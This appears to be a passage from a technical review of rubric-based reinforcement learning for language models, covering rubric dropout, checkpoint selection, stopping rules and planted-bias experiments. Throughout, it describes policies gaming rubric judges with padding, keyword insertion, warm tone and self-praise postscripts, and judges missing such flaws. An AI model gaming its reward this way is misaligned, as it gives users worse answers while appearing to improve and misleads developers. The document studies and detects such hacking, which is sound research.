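*Rubric Dropout* mainly tested a remedy. At each training step, a program removes a new random share of each rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so they remain comparable, and at least three criteria always stay. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

On average, this hardly changes which answers the reward favors. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's mark on it and the average mark in the group. If each criterion disappears independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead over the group, $u$, has

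$$
\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2
$$

The average lead shrinks by the same factor for every answer, and GRPO's normalization largely removes that factor. But the variance depends on how many criteria contribute to the lead. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria removed, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore earns a much less reliable reward than a broad improvement does.

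Peak scores in the 8B runs were nearly the same with and without dropout, but the later scores held up better.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak → late average | Science, peak → late average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 → 28.2 | 67.5 → 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 → 29.2 | 69.4 → 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 → 30.1 | 69.8 → 57.4 |

Dropout changes only how consistently the model is rewarded for meeting each criterion. The training judge and the wording of the criteria stay the same. The improvement therefore suggests that a fixed list, which rewards the same shortcut at every step, is part of the cause. It can't be the whole cause, because with half the criteria removed the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, about three quarters of the 21.5-point fall without dropout.

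One reason may be that a criterion removed half the time still earns Claude reward the other half. Another is that a paraphrase of a removed criterion often stays in the rubric. When the researchers removed groups of similarly worded criteria together, Claude's late science scores rose by a further 1.5 to 2.2 points. Neither version corrects the training judge's errors, which still earn Claude reward whenever the affected criterion is present.

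The pattern of gains across criteria also fits this account. By step 600, removing half the criteria had raised the pass rate from 31.3% to 44.0% on medical criteria about the user's context, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% on those about communication. In science, criteria requiring a comparison gained 14 points and those requiring an example gained 4. A fixed template can supply headings and examples for any question, but a useful comparison depends on the question.

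The medical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers trained the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria removed, and its late averages were 26.2 and 23.1. The single run without dropout averaged 23.2, so only the first of the two runs beat it, by 3 points. The two runs had identical settings but differed by 3.1 points, more than the 1 to 2 points that dropout added in the 8B medical runs. The science gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance, although they also come from single runs.

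Xia and colleagues also tested dropout and found late gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't use a judge, but 4 points there is only about eight questions. A modest benefit therefore seems likely. The variance explanation is less certain, and the researchers who proposed it describe it as intuition. In their medical runs, removing 60% of the criteria gave a lower late score than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric remained at each step to represent a good answer.

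### Choosing a checkpoint with a held-out grader

Goel and colleagues used a second judge to decide which version of their research-planning model to keep. This judge, Claude Sonnet 4, used the same rubrics and guidelines as the training judge to grade plans for a separate set of validation goals. Both judges' scores rose at first, but around step 120 Claude's began to diverge from the training judge's, which kept rising. The researchers chose the checkpoint at step 100.

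Breaking the score down by guideline helped explain the divergence. Plans became more specific early in training, and both judges scored them higher for it. After about step 140, the training judge's specificity scores kept rising but Claude's did not. When the researchers read the later plans, they found more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training judge's scores.

The best stopping step varied between models. It was step 100 for Gemma-3-4B and step 200 for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, according to Claude's validation scores, though all three trained on machine-learning goals with the same training judge. The 30B model stopped at step 100 in machine learning and step 140 in medicine.

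Claude was also one of the three judges on the jury that scored the final models. The test goals were new, but a checkpoint chosen because Claude rated it highly has an advantage when Claude is a judge. The human experts had no part in choosing the checkpoint, so their judgments were a less biased test. Their preference shows that the model at step 100 was better than the base model, but not that stopping there was better than continuing to step 200, because they saw no later version. Including some pairs from a later checkpoint would have tested the decision to stop.

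That test would have been useful because Claude often disagreed with the experts' majority. A judge that is poor at choosing between two individual plans can still detect a change in the average, but the study has no evidence on whether Claude did.

### When most of the loss comes early

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a case where waiting 100 steps would have been far too long. For the checkpoint analysis, the researchers retrained their medical models with three random seeds and graded them on 300 prompts using HealthBench's consensus criteria, which test whether an answer suits the situation.

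| Reward | Before training | Step 50 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55.8 | 35.9 | 23.8 |
| ProRubric | 55.8 | 50.3 | 35.3 |

The weighted sum lost 32 points, about 20 of them by step 50. With ProRubric, which gives credit only for complete groups of criteria, about three quarters of the loss came after step 50. At every checkpoint, all three weighted-sum policies scored below all three ProRubric policies, so differences between seeds don't explain the contrast.

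The researchers saved most of their models every 50 steps, so most of the decline had already happened by the first measurement after the start. The score may have fallen steadily until then, or it may have improved briefly at step 10 before falling. If it fell from the beginning, the base model was the best checkpoint and no stopping rule could have helped, so the developer would have to change the reward instead.

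The divergence point also depends on what the independent measure tests. Scores on criteria that reward content can keep rising while answers become less suitable for the person asking, so a developer should plot at least one measure that padding can't raise.

These results support checking often at the start, for example at steps 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50, and less often later if the curves are steady. Step numbers are only a rough guide to how much a policy has changed. Mahmoud and colleagues used about four times the learning rate of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and roughly twice as many prompts per step, so their policies may have changed much more in 50 steps. A developer could instead run a check each time the training rubric score rises by a few points, so that the schedule depends on how fast the policy is changing.

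Frequent checks with a strong judge cost less than its price per token suggests, because it marks far fewer answers than the training judge. According to *Rubric Dropout*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. In science, GPT-4o-mini marked roughly 20,000 training answers between two checks, while Claude marked 703 answers per check. The researchers ran these checks on the full ResearchQA validation set and narrowed it to 368 prompts afterwards. If each answer takes about the same number of tokens to mark, Claude added around two thirds to the cost of grading. With 300 prompts per check, it would have added less than a third.

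### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric as part of its instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

$$
\Delta_t = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell_t(o_{ij} \mid x_i) - \ell_t(o_{ij} \mid x_i, C_i)\right]
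$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the $j$th of $K$ answers that the policy at step $t$ generates for prompt $x_i$ when given rubric $C_i$, $N$ is the number of prompts, and $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability per token.

The gap measures how far the policy's ordinary behavior is from its behavior when it has the rubric. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it. The gap is −0.25, and since $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$, a typical token is about 78% as likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same answers either way. If training teaches the policy to satisfy rubrics without seeing them, the gap should shrink toward zero.

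In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the reference panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). The gap kept closing to the end of training with the strong training judge, but with the weak one it stopped closing partway through and then leveled off or widened. In every run, the gap's best step was within 100 steps of the panel's, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint.

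The researchers repeated the weak medical run with larger policies. Across the three sizes, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on the panel's score. The checkpoint chosen by the training judge's score fell 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. Choosing by the gap worked, but in these runs even a bad choice of checkpoint lowered the panel's score only slightly.

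High correlations over a whole run are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will be strongly correlated. The timing of the peak is better evidence, but it is hard to determine. In the smallest of these runs, for example, the panel's score was 0.379 at step 250, 0.369 at 300 and 0.379 at 350.

The gap could also close for a bad reason, if the answers written with the rubric got worse until they resembled the ordinary ones. The researchers checked both weak-judge runs and found that the answers written with the rubric didn't deteriorate. The panel's scores for them stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Length doesn't explain the signal either, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

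The most serious limitation is that the gap measures closeness to the rubric's criteria, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. In the strong medical run, the gap kept closing through the final checkpoint, even though that checkpoint lost to the base model when judges compared them without a rubric. When GPT-5.4 compared successive checkpoints with the base model, the trained policies fell behind on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety in all four runs. A developer who relied on the gap would have continued training. The gap is useful as an easily computed warning of judge errors, but it needs a rubric-free comparison alongside it.

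### Splitting the score into dimensions

The marks that produce the reward contain information that the total hides. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. If $r_d$ is the score on dimension $d$ and $W_d$ the total weight of its criteria, the training rubric score is

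$$
r = \sum_d \frac{W_d}{\sum_{d'} W_{d'}}\, r_d
$$

The score on a dimension with little weight can fall while the total rises. If conciseness has 5% of the weight and drops from 70 to 40 while everything else rises from 60 to 75, the total still goes up, from 60.5 to about 73.

Something similar happened in their chat run. The total score kept rising while the communication style score stagnated, and the score on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight within communication style, fell steadily. Between steps 400 and 600, the average answer became 38% longer. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares chat answers, reached 70.8% and then averaged 67.4% over the last 200 steps, still above the base model's 61.8%.

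The researchers also calculated what was left of each dimension's score after subtracting the part predictable from the others. By this measure, factual reliability declined along with communication style. This result is harder to interpret. If a dimension stays flat while related ones rise, its predicted score rises too, so it appears to fall. The conciseness result is more convincing because it comes directly from the marks.

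They then tested whether the uneven weights were responsible. Their alternative reward compares the answers to a prompt separately on each dimension, puts the results on a common scale and averages them equally. The total score rose about as fast as before, but late in training the Arena-Hard win rate was 72.5% instead of 67.4%, and conciseness held up better. In medicine, where the weights were already more even, the new reward raised the late HealthBench score by only 1.9 points. Both results support the idea that heavily weighted dimensions were improving at the expense of the others.

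Giving the dimensions equal weight without a common scale made the results worse, with a late win rate of 64.8%. The researchers attribute this to the dimensions whose scores vary most between answers, which then dominate the total. This may be one reason simple reweighting has had so little effect in other experiments.

Splitting the score by dimension takes almost no extra work because it reuses marks the training judge has already made. It also inherits that judge's errors, so a dimension's score can rise because the judge gave credit by mistake. It cannot track a quality that no criterion covers, and the results depend on how someone chose to divide the rubric. A falling score on one dimension is therefore a good reason to investigate, but steady scores are weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

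### A workable stopping rule

It is better to set a stopping rule before training starts, because a developer who watches a noisy curve without one can always find a reason to continue or to stop. The rule needs an independent measure, a schedule of checks, a way to smooth out noise, and a tolerance, which is the largest decline the developer will ignore.

In the invented series below, a reference judge uses held-out criteria to grade answers to the same 300 prompts every 20 training steps. The developer averages each score with the two before it, and stops training when this average is more than 1 point below its best value and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excludes zero.

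| Step | Training rubric score | Independent score | Average of the last three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 40.0 | |
| 20 | 58 | 42.5 | |
| 40 | 63 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| 60 | 67 | 46.3 | 44.3 |
| 80 | 70 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| 100 | 73 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| 120 | 75 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| 140 | 77 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
| 160 | 79 | 43.5 | 44.6 |
| 180 | 80 | 43.0 | 43.9 |

Without smoothing, a 1-point tolerance would have stopped training at step 80, because the score had just dropped from 46.3 to 45.2. The drop was noise, and the score was higher again at step 100.

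To estimate the uncertainty in the drop, the developer resamples the prompts, as in an expert comparison, and recalculates the drop each time. Suppose this gives a margin of 1.6 points. At step 160, the average is 1.5 points below its best, which exceeds the tolerance, but the interval is −0.1 to 3.1, so training continues. At step 180, the drop is 2.2 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 3.8, and training stops.

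The average score is highest across steps 60, 80 and 100, so the developer keeps the middle one, step 80. Step 80 scored lower than the other two, but the differences are within the noise. Picking the highest single score would have favored step 100 partly by luck. If the developer had compared models only at the end of training, they would have seen a gain of 3 points over the base model and missed the better version.

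The interval makes the drop look somewhat more certain than it is, because it is calculated as if the developer had picked the best average in advance. The highest of several averages is probably a little too high by chance, which exaggerates the drop. Every additional check is also another chance for a false alarm. Requiring the drop to persist for two checks would reduce the risk but would add 20 steps of training. A false alarm does little harm if the developer has saved everything needed to resume training.

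The developer should apply the same rule separately to a second measure that covers what rubrics tend to miss, such as the win rate against the base model when judged without a rubric. If the two measures were averaged, a gain in coverage could hide a loss in usefulness. If the second measure has already fallen by more than its tolerance at the first few checks, the developer should revise the reward instead of looking for a better stopping point.

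The policy appears to have gained 6.1 points by step 80, but the developer used the same scores to select that checkpoint. The final estimate should come from a measure the developer did not use for selection, such as new prompts with an unused rubric and a different judge, or a blinded expert comparison. If the gain on that measure is 4 points, the developer should report 4 rather than 6.1.

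## Testing the checks with planted flaws and edited answers

A stopping rule works only if the independent measure responds to the flaw the policy has learned. Ordinary training studies can't test this, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. If a reference judge's scores don't decline, the answers may be fine or the judge may have failed to detect the flaw.

Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing the flaw themselves. They can deliberately reward a useless habit and see which measures detect it when the policy learns it. They can also damage an answer in a known way and see whether its score falls.

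### A bonus for a useless habit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training setup called CHERRL that adds a planted bias to an ordinary rubric reward. One judge, the clean judge, scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a particular feature that the rubric doesn't ask for. The reward is

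$$
J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \, b
$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer that earns 0.6 from the clean judge and has the feature gets 1.1, more than a perfect answer without it. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see how much of a rising reward comes from the bonus.

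Each training run had one of four planted biases. The word bias rewards certain expressions, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free to ask". The tone bias rewards warm or reassuring phrases. The self-praise bias rewards claims that the answer is good, such as a postscript saying it meets every requirement. The format bias rewards a rigid layout. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with each bias on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints, and on HealthBench. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

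### When a habit counts as learned

Wang and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which two signals pass their thresholds. One signal is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score. These differ only by the bonus, so the gap equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers that receive it. The thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 therefore correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers receiving the bonus.

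The other signal is the share of answers with a reward of at least 0.99 that show the habit, according to a fixed text-matching rule. Its thresholds are 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The researchers smooth both signals over five steps, then find the onset for each of the 12 combinations of thresholds. They report the most common onset, with the earliest and latest as a range.

Neither signal requires the clean score to fall, so the onset marks when the habit becomes common, not when the answers get worse. An answer with the bonus needs only 0.49 from the clean judge to count as high-scoring, while an answer without it needs 0.99. This makes the habit look more common among high-scoring answers than it is overall.

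The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In those six, the full reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
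| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not exploited | Not reported |
| HealthBench | Format | Not exploited | Not reported |

The odds ratio measures how often the feature accompanies good answers in the first 60 steps. If $B$ means that an answer has the feature and $T$ that the clean judge gives it more than 0.5, the ratio is

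$$
\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T) \,/\, (1 - P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T) \,/\, (1 - P(B \mid \text{not } T))}
$$

A value of 1 means no association. If 10% of good answers and 18% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads along with them, while one common in poor answers must first overcome the ordinary rubric reward.

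Within each dataset, the onsets follow the odds ratios exactly, but each has only three exploited runs. The researchers also repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and conclude that the link still held, but their figures don't support this. At both bonus sizes, the VerInstruct format bias had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench word bias (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet its onset came much later (step 316 against 133, and 262 against 70), so the odds ratio can't be the only influence on timing.

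How easily the policy can produce the feature also matters. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, tone and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly after its onset, whatever the size of the bonus.

A feature that the policy almost never produces may go undiscovered, because GRPO can reward it only when it appears in a group of sampled answers. If one answer in 1,000 has the feature, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 will include one that does. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains why the policy didn't exploit the flaw in the two runs, but they didn't test this by training for longer.

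Arithmetic experiments reviewed by Gupta and Joshi support this account. The damage depended on the reward a trigger brought multiplied by how often the policy initially produced it. A checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

### Which benchmarks noticed

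Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on other benchmarks. The benchmark closest to the training task was IFBench for the VerInstruct policies and HealthBench itself for the HealthBench policies. In IFBench, a program checks whether answers follow instructions.

| Training | IFBench or HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.7 / 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
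| **VerInstruct, no planted bias** | **33.3** | **8.5** | **4.4** |
| VerInstruct, words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct, format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| **HealthBench, no planted bias** | **47.4** | **10.6** | **4.1** |
| HealthBench, words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench, tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

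On the benchmark closest to their training, all six biased policies scored 3.0 to 11.3 points below the policy trained without a planted bias. They often lost little or nothing on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. The VerInstruct self-praise policy had the lowest IFBench score but beat its unbiased counterpart on Arena-Hard by 2 points. Wang and colleagues think the Arena-Hard judge may reward some of these habits. The damage may also not extend to ordinary chat, and differences this small between single runs could be noise. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have missed a planted flaw.

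The result also depends on which model the policy is compared with. Developers rarely have a second policy trained on the same reward without its flaws, so they usually compare with the base model. Compared with the base model, the HealthBench policies with the word and tone biases improved by 1.6 and 0.4 points, respectively. A developer would see a small improvement, although training without the bonus would have gained 4.6 points.

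The unbiased policies aren't a perfect standard either. Both scored below the base model on WritingBench, and the one trained on VerInstruct also lost 1.8 points on Arena-Hard. Their reward has no planted bias, but it still includes any biases the clean judge has.

Two of the researchers checked the clean judge by scoring answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reasonably close, but they don't report whether the difference grew after the policies learned their habits. If the clean judge also gives some credit for self-praise, the real decline was larger than the measured one.

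### Finding the onset in the training log

Because CHERRL supplies an onset for each run, it can also test methods for detecting onsets. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log, which contains the step, prompt, answer, rubric and total reward, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what habit has developed, measures how common it is at several steps, and narrows down when it began.

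With Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's estimates were within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. In the format run, its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the 142-step reference range. Its errors totaled 120 steps over all six runs. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps with the same Qwen model and 420 with Claude Haiku. A simpler monitor that judged a few answers at each of 16 fixed steps missed all three HealthBench habits, even when it was given the reward.

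The agent can correctly identify when a problem began but name the wrong cause. With Qwen3.5-397B, it dated the HealthBench self-praise habit to within one step but labeled it a format template. A developer who acted on that diagnosis would have changed the wrong part of the reward. In a development run with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631, where the habit was most obvious, instead of step 116.

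The agent read complete logs after training had ended, so these results don't show that it could have stopped a run in time. Wang and colleagues also tested it only on the six runs where the policy had exploited the bonus, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. That rate is important because successful training also changes a policy's style. Testing the agent on the two unexploited runs and the two unbiased ones would have cost about five cents per run.

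Real habits are probably harder to find than these planted ones. Each run had only one bias, and a text-matching rule could recognize its effects. Five of the researchers also rated 120 answers without knowing their training step and agreed closely on how visible the habit was (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90). A subtle medical error, or several weaknesses that the policy exploits together, would be less obvious.

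### Editing answers before training

Edited answers can show what a reward encourages before anyone trains on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed each of the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases in a specified way and measured the change in reward. For the five-week-old with a fever, an edit that names an item could add the word "dehydration" without explaining what to look for, and an edit that deletes the key advice would remove the instruction to go to the emergency department.

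The table shows the average change on a 100-point scale. The last column repeats each reward's later score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, on which the base model scored 54.1.

| Reward | Name an item | Add a needless test | Delete key advice | Paraphrase | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +7.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, plus a general criterion | +3.0 | −4.6 | −0.5 | +1.7 | 34.2 |
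| Same criteria in groups | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.1 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | +1.4 | −4.5 | −1.2 | +1.0 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | +2.2 | −5.8 | −2.2 | +1.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, plus a general criterion | −3.9 | −9.4 | −0.2 | +1.1 | 43.1 |

The paraphrase serves as a control because it keeps the answer's meaning, yet it still changes the reward by 1 to 2 points. Under the weighted sum, naming an item adds 7.3 points, well above the paraphrase's effect, while mentioning only the general topic changes almost nothing (−0.4). Adding a needless high-risk test doesn't lower the reward. Deleting the most important advice lowers it by 0.9 points, so an answer that drops this advice and names one more item would gain about 6 points if the two effects add up.

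These figures indicate how training will change the policy. The weighted sum gave the most credit for naming and produced the worst trained policy, while the reward that penalized naming and needless tests most heavily produced the best. The pattern is less consistent for the rewards in between. For example, grouping the original criteria removed the credit for naming, but the resulting policy did slightly worse than ProRubric's.

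Deleting the key advice lowered the score by at most 2.2 points under any of the rewards. Some answers may already have failed the relevant criteria, so the deletion could not lower their scores further, or the judge may not have noticed the deletion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that the second explanation is realistic. When the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged, the judge kept its original verdict in 67.8% of cases for one model's answers and 83.2% for another's. A person should therefore check some of the edited answers before concluding that a rubric has a gap.

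The test was less successful at predicting differences between fields. Naming an item changed the score by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, 1.3 in writing and −0.8 in science. The test correctly ranked medicine as the most vulnerable field, but it ranked science as the safest, although science policies later lost more appropriateness than dialogue policies.

Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in all four fields, by 10.8 points in science and 18 to 23 in the others. That could explain the decline in science, but then writing should have declined too, and the trained policy improved there. The edits show what raises the reward, but whether readers are worse off when the policy produces more of it depends on the task.

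The CHERRL runs suggest that a prediction also has to account for how often the policy will try the behavior. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures both how readily a judge accepts each kind of empty answer and how often the policy writes one before training. Even so, a developer can test only the tricks they think of, and a policy may discover others.

### Editing answers to test another rubric

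The same method can show whether a gain on one rubric carries over to another. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Terra answer 105 HealthBench questions and then edit each answer to satisfy every criterion in a model-written rubric. They measured how the edits affected performance on the physicians' criteria, which were not used in the editing.

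Only rubrics by Claude Opus 5 produced a clear gain. The edited answers met, on balance, 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. Rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced no significant gain. But when the researchers had GPT-5.6-Terra edit the answers to fail the model-written criteria, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met.

A model-written rubric may therefore be more useful for detecting declines than for proving improvement. If answers score lower on it, they will probably score lower on physicians' criteria too, but a higher score may mean very little. The result could be different for a small policy. GPT-5.6-Terra's original answers may already have covered the obvious points, leaving unusual requirements that a second rubric writer would be unlikely to include. A 4-billion-parameter model misses more of the obvious points,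 which a rubric can help it add.

Asking a strong model to look for faults in a rubric is a poor substitute for such tests. Aich and colleagues planted eight kinds of defect, such as missing or duplicate criteria, in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect or say there was none. It was right for 56.7% of the rubrics and recognized only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound. A developer who relied on it would spend a lot of time repairing sound rubrics.

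### When the correct answer is known in advance

Another way to supply a known flaw is to ask for something the evidence can't support. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 such tasks, each with a list of claims an honest answer may and may not make. One task is to give the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the supplied documents report no prevention trials. One criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit for "0.0%", as if the absence of trials showed that the drug has no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

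The researchers tested rubrics written by 11 models on 150 of the tasks. They counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. This happened on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics.

These percentages still rely on a model to decide which answers are dishonest. Qin and colleagues varied that model on 45 difficult tasks while keeping the rubrics, answers and scores fixed. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two models flagged all 15 answers that Claude flagged, but this agreement doesn't prove that those verdicts are correct, because the researchers also found that some of the reference answers they had treated as honest left out points that the task required.
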